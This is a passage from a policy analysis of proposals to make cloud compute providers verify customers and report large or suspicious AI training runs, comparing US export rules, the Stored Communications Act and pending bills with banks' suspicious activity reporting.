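"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At peak speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is stricter than the speed limit that Seferis and Fist suggested for catching split training runs. BIS adds up the compute at data centers that are networked to work as one, but a customer might still stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators.

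To comply, an operator has to know where its customers' parent companies are headquartered, which is a strong reason to run KYC checks. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. From their applications, BIS should learn about some of the largest Chinese users of rented chips. The rule also includes a reporting duty for exporters, but it concerns chips going to certain American-owned facilities in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

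The November rule appears to leave out data centers in the United States. Export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so chips that never leave the US would not need a license. A Chinese company could still rent from a data center in Virginia, unless the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law gave BIS authority over the rental itself.

### The Stored Communications Act

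The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer storage or processing to the public, such as cloud providers, from voluntarily giving customers' content or records to the government. Content would include code and training data. Records would include the customer's name, bills and chip-hours, the main information that a report on a training run would need.

The government can demand records with a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the type of record. But investigators must already know which customers to ask about, and suspicious activity reports are meant to help them identify those customers.

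The restriction on records applies only to disclosure to the government. The law lets providers share records with one another, so it should not prevent the information sharing that Egan and Heim proposed. However, if providers discovered a split training run that way, they could have trouble telling Commerce about it.

The Act has exceptions, such as for emergencies that threaten someone's life and for disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. An unexplained training run would usually fit neither. Consent is more promising, because a provider could probably require customers to agree by contract to the reporting of large training runs. That would work best for the biggest contracts, which the parties negotiate anyway, though a customer with something to hide could look for a provider that did not require consent.

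The Act was also a problem for the 2024 rule, which required providers to hand over protected records without specifying how they could comply with both. An agency cannot create an exception to an act of Congress by regulation, so a customer might have challenged the reports in court.

### The Cloud Security Act and its earlier draft

Gottheimer and Moolenaar's *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, would amend the Stored Communications Act's provisions on content and records. Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), says providers could then voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

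A related amendment, written for the 2027 defense bill, sets conditions for such a disclosure. The provider must have a good-faith belief, so an honest mistake would not make the report illegal. The report must concern a "specified foreign entity" and include only what is reasonably necessary, which should usually mean identity and usage records, not the customer's training data.

Gottheimer's January draft takes the term "specified foreign entity" from the tax code, which the June bill also cites. Congress added the definition in 2025 to keep clean-energy tax credits from going to companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It covers companies on several US government lists, businesses based in or controlled from those four countries, and citizens of those countries who are not also US citizens or permanent residents.

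This definition fits AI training poorly. It would cover a Chinese student renting a single chip but not a European company training a dangerous model. It would cover a smuggler's front company in Malaysia only if someone in China or one of the other three countries controlled it, and the provider would have to suspect that control before it could report the company.

The amendment would not require a provider to verify anyone's identity or report anything. Yet in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), Moolenaar said the June bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying users' identity. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also described the bill as a KYC requirement, in words that match the January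 draft, which was probably still circulating.

The January draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have given Commerce 180 days to write regulations requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to notify the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) if anyone associated with a specified foreign entity was using their service. If Commerce then found such a customer using the service for cyberattacks, it would have had to ban the customer.

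Although the draft's title mentions AI training, its notification duty does not depend on training, a compute threshold or suspicion. A Chinese retailer hosting a website on American servers would have triggered a notice, and agencies could have received many such notices for each one about AI. The draft also left the Stored Communications Act unchanged. A court might well decide that a specific command from Congress overrides that law's older prohibition, but providers would have risked a ruling that it does not.

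The June bill, the Cloud Security Act, addresses the legal risk of reporting customers but does not require companies to report them. A cloud company that ignored a suspicious customer would break no reporting rule and would keep the customer's money, whereas a bank that ignores a suspicious transaction can face a penalty. A mandatory scheme would probably still need an exception like the one in the bill.

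### The 2027 defense bill

The Cloud Security Act went to the House Judiciary Committee on June 30, 2026. The annual defense bill offered a quicker route, since Congress passes one almost every year. The House passed its 2027 version on July 23, but *Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, does not list the cloud amendment among his successful provisions.

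Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that supporters of tighter chip controls were also trying to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, that act would require companies with export licenses to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that their chips had gone to the wrong place or the wrong user. This requirement is closer to a SAR than anything in the cloud bills, because it is mandatory and depends on evidence of wrongdoing. But the duty falls on the chip exporter and would not cover a customer who rents properly exported chips for a suspicious purpose.

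The Record reported that Senate Democrats held up the defense bill over the summer in a dispute about Iran. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The House and Senate still had to agree on a common text, so they could still add or remove provisions on chips and cloud customers.

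## Would the reports be useful? Banking experience and objections

The US government has never collected suspicious activity reports from cloud companies, so the best evidence on whether these reports would help comes from banks. Investigators consult banks' reports constantly but rarely open a case because of one.

### What investigators do with banks' reports

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million SARs, half a million more than three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Government users searched the database more than 63.9 million times.

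The clearest figures on results come from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators. The IRS reports that the main subject was linked to at least one SAR in nearly 80 percent of their investigations that year. But only 11.7 percent of the investigations started from a Bank Secrecy Act report of any kind. According to FinCEN, SARs accounted for 89.3 percent of those, so about one investigation in ten began with a SAR.

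*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the reports started about 275 IRS investigations in the year, or one for every 17,500 SARs. The ratio makes the system look worse than it is because it leaves out every other agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to banks' reports, though FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report.

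Anthony also argues that if the reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect, those investigators could get the same records with a warrant. By the same reasoning, requiring compute providers to keep good records would be enough to help investigators who know which customer they are after. Reporting is worth the extra work only if it identifies customers investigators weren't already looking at.

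Reports triggered by size alone are used less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that from 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to view about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed in that period. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusted, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and a threshold that kept pace with inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

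FinCEN offers no similar count for SARs. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use SARs, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports were useful.

### Why banks file so many

Banks filed too few reports until the 1985 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim conclude from this that a reporting duty needs to be backed by visible punishment.

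The threat of punishment also encourages banks to report too much. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, including a fine on TD Bank. A bank that fails to file a required report may face a penalty like that, while a needless report takes only some staff time, and the law protects the bank from a lawsuit by the customer. Banks therefore file when in doubt, a practice called *defensive filing*.

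The American Bankers Association told FinCEN that 25 to 50 percent of SARs concern structuring and have "minimal law enforcement value", according to *What 111 industry voices told FinCEN about the future of AML* (Perelman, 2026). The association represents companies that would like to file less, so its figure deserves some caution. America's Credit Unions (2025), another trade group, complained that SAR narratives take a lot of time to write and that its members hear little back from law enforcement.

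Anthony puts the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year. Egan and Heim cite $40.7 billion for 2022. Both figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and both cover all financial-crime compliance, of which SARs are only a part.

US regulators have started to reduce what they expect of banks. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by the regulators in October 2025, states that deposits close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a SAR. A bank also need not review a customer again after filing, or write down why it decided not to file. The guidance did not change the law. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity every 90 days, and over the years people came to treat the suggestion as a requirement to review each customer again.

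In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) went further, proposing that once a bank had set up a proper program, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The proposal was still pending in October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. FinCEN has also delayed until 2028 a rule that would bring investment advisers into the SAR system.

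### Which lessons carry over

Compute providers would probably file far fewer reports than banks do. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers at a handful of companies, and at that scale officials could read every report. Defensive filing would then harm the government less than it does in banking, but it could still hurt customers, since each report would reveal a named company's plans.

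The volume of reports stays low only if officials keep updating the threshold. Inflation took 51 years to shrink the real value of the $10,000 cash threshold by a factor of about seven. At the growth rates Egan and Heim cited, a fixed FLOP threshold would fall behind by the same factor in one and a half to three years.

Enforcement may be harder than in banking. Egan and Heim worried that a new regulator would know much less about cloud computing than the companies it oversaw, and suggested bringing in outside experts. The low volume of reports also makes violations harder to detect. Examiners know something is wrong when a large bank files no SARs for a year, but a cloud company that files none may have no suspicious customers.

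Another problem is that officials writing a guide to suspicious AI training would have very few confirmed cases to put in it, so the first reports would rest largely on guesses. Bank staff, by contrast, learn what to look for from FinCEN's alerts, advisories and similar papers. FinCEN published 12 of these in fiscal 2025, on subjects such as Iranian oil smuggling and Chinese money-laundering networks, and based some of them on patterns in earlier reports.

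A less well-known part of the banking system might suit compute better at first than suspicious activity reporting. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators with a suspect ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they hold an account for that person. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. A similar request to cloud companies would need an exception to the Stored Communications Act or a legal order, but the companies would not have to judge what is suspicious.

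Section 314(b) lets banks share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing, a little over 1 percent of the total. Cloud companies might need to share information more than banks do, to catch training runs split across providers.

### Reporting something that isn't a crime

A SAR usually points toward a suspected crime. Laundering money is illegal, and so is whatever produced the money. Training a large AI model, by contrast, is generally lawful, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that a compute threshold treats anyone who crosses it as a likely wrongdoer.

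ITIF added that banks see the content of a transaction, while cloud companies generally can't see what their customers are doing. A bank can see money going to a company under sanctions, but a cloud provider sees a month of heavy chip use, which looks much the same whether the model is for designing drugs or for hacking.

One reply is that export controls define an offense. If a customer is obtaining computing power that the law forbids it to have, the provider can report that violation without anyone having to decide whether the model is dangerous. Egan and Heim's scheme could also enforce safety rules if Congress made those rules binding, because training a model without the required precautions would then be a violation in itself.

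The other reply is that a threshold report, like a bank's report of a large cash deposit, doesn't require an offense. ITIF missed this distinction when it gave cash transactions over $10,000 as an example of what banks report in SARs. But this reply only works for a rule based on size, and doesn't help a provider decide whether to report a smaller customer whose activity looks odd.

Reuters found in Chinese procurement documents that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, though US export controls barred it from buying them. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, cites the case as a reason to require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks and file reports.

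| Rule or proposal | Would Amazon have had to report the university? |
|---|---|
| Current law | No. BIS does not treat renting chips as an export, and cloud companies have no duty to report |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Almost certainly not. The university has strong links to a country of concern, but the scheme applies only above the compute threshold |
| Commerce's 2024 proposed rule | Almost certainly not, though Amazon or its reseller would have had to verify and record who the customer was |
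| Gottheimer's January 2026 draft | Probably, because it covered any use by a customer associated with certain Chinese entities |
| Cloud Security Act | No, but Amazon could have chosen to report suspected misuse |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not directly. BIS could have required a license, and using the chips without one would then have been a violation |

A university project would probably be far too small to trigger the threshold report. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. Export controls would not have given Amazon grounds for a report either, because they did not cover rentals, so there was no clear violation to suspect.

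Gottheimer's draft would have covered the university only by covering nearly every Chinese customer. The Remote Access Security Act seems like the better fix because it could create the missing offense, which would give providers a specific violation to report. The university also seems to have made little effort to hide, since journalists found it in public documents. A customer that wanted to hide could rent through an American shell company, because about 99 percent of the companies that once had to report their owners to FinCEN are now exempt, according to GAO.

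### Developers that own their chips

A reporting duty on cloud companies wouldn't cover developers that train models in their own data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to the Lawfare article *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). These three companies would file most of the reports on other developers, but they also develop AI models and could train them without filing any reports.

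In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough at the time for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, but nobody knew how many contained AI chips. A KYC scheme could help fill that gap, but one limited to rentals would miss the chips that companies keep for their own use.

Egan and Heim suggested extending the duty to in-house compute above the threshold. That works for a threshold report, since a company can report its own large training run as easily as a customer's. A suspicious activity report makes little sense here, because the company would have to report suspicions about itself. Employees would be a better source, and Egan and Heim wanted to reward them for reporting violations. FinCEN's whistleblower program evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal 2025.

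### Customers who go elsewhere

ITIF expected law-abiding foreign customers to switch to non-American providers if using an American one meant the US government would learn about their AI work. It pointed to France, where cloud security rules already keep American companies from qualifying as "trusted", partly because of fears about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that helps American investigators get data from servers abroad. Allison and Triolo reported that a group of French experts had warned President Macron that the proposed US reporting rule threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

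Losing customers matters less if the reports are meant to keep advanced chips from China's military than if they are meant to show who is training dangerous models. A Chinese customer that leaves Amazon has to find another provider with comparable chips, and BIS's November 2026 rule makes it harder for foreign data centers to be that provider. But when any customer leaves, even a harmless French startup, the government learns less about the field as a whole.

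Egan and Heim answered with their proposed counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Members put the task force's 40 recommendations into their own laws, and banks check customers from countries on its high-risk list more closely. A separate network, the Egmont Group, connects 182 agencies that receive banks' reports. FinCEN sent 1,115 responses to 1,131 foreign requests in fiscal 2025.

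Allison and Triolo preferred a looser arrangement in which AI developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that a foreign customer had notified its government. A French developer would probably mind this much less than a report to the Commerce Department. The arrangement would also cover developers that own their chips, because whoever trains the model would have to report. Its weakness is China. Allison and Triolo thought China would be hard to bring in, though more likely to join a deal on AI safety among many countries than to accept an American demand.

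### Privacy and the Constitution

A report can be sensitive even if it contains no code or training data. The 2024 proposed rule asked for details such as training dates and past breaches, which ITIF called confidential business information that customers don't want their cloud company to share. ITIF also warned that providers would collect scanned passports and company papers that hackers could steal, and that European privacy regulators would object.

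The visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security replies that KYC rules would leave customers' private content alone, and that banks already flag suspicious activity without anyone calling it surveillance of customers' finances. Anthony does call it surveillance, and argues that the government should need a warrant to search Americans' financial records and that the Bank Secrecy Act lets it avoid the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

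The courts have mostly sided with the government on banking. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in ordinary records that belong to their bank. The Court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location even though the phone company held them. Invoices and chip-hours resemble bank records more than a log of someone's movements. A duty to report what a customer's code does would be harder to defend.

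Allison and Triolo raised a different legal doubt. The executive orders behind the 2024 rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that gives the president broad powers in a declared emergency. They thought stretching the law to cover routine reporting could lead to a court challenge, and that a defeat might weaken the US sanctions system, which depends on the same law. Congress could avoid that risk by passing a statute that requires the reports.

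### Smaller providers

A GAO study found that small banks carry a heavier compliance burden for their size, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). ITIF predicted similar problems for cloud providers, whose staff would have to check identity papers and company registrations from around the world in many languages, delaying service to new foreign customers.

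Egan and Heim thought the burden would be light because the companies able to host a frontier training run, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, can afford a compliance department. ITIF had in mind a rule that covered every foreign account, including free trials. A small provider with a few hundred chips would have no work to do under Egan and Heim's threshold but a great deal under the 2024 rule. The lower thresholds that would help catch split training runs would also cover many of these smaller companies.
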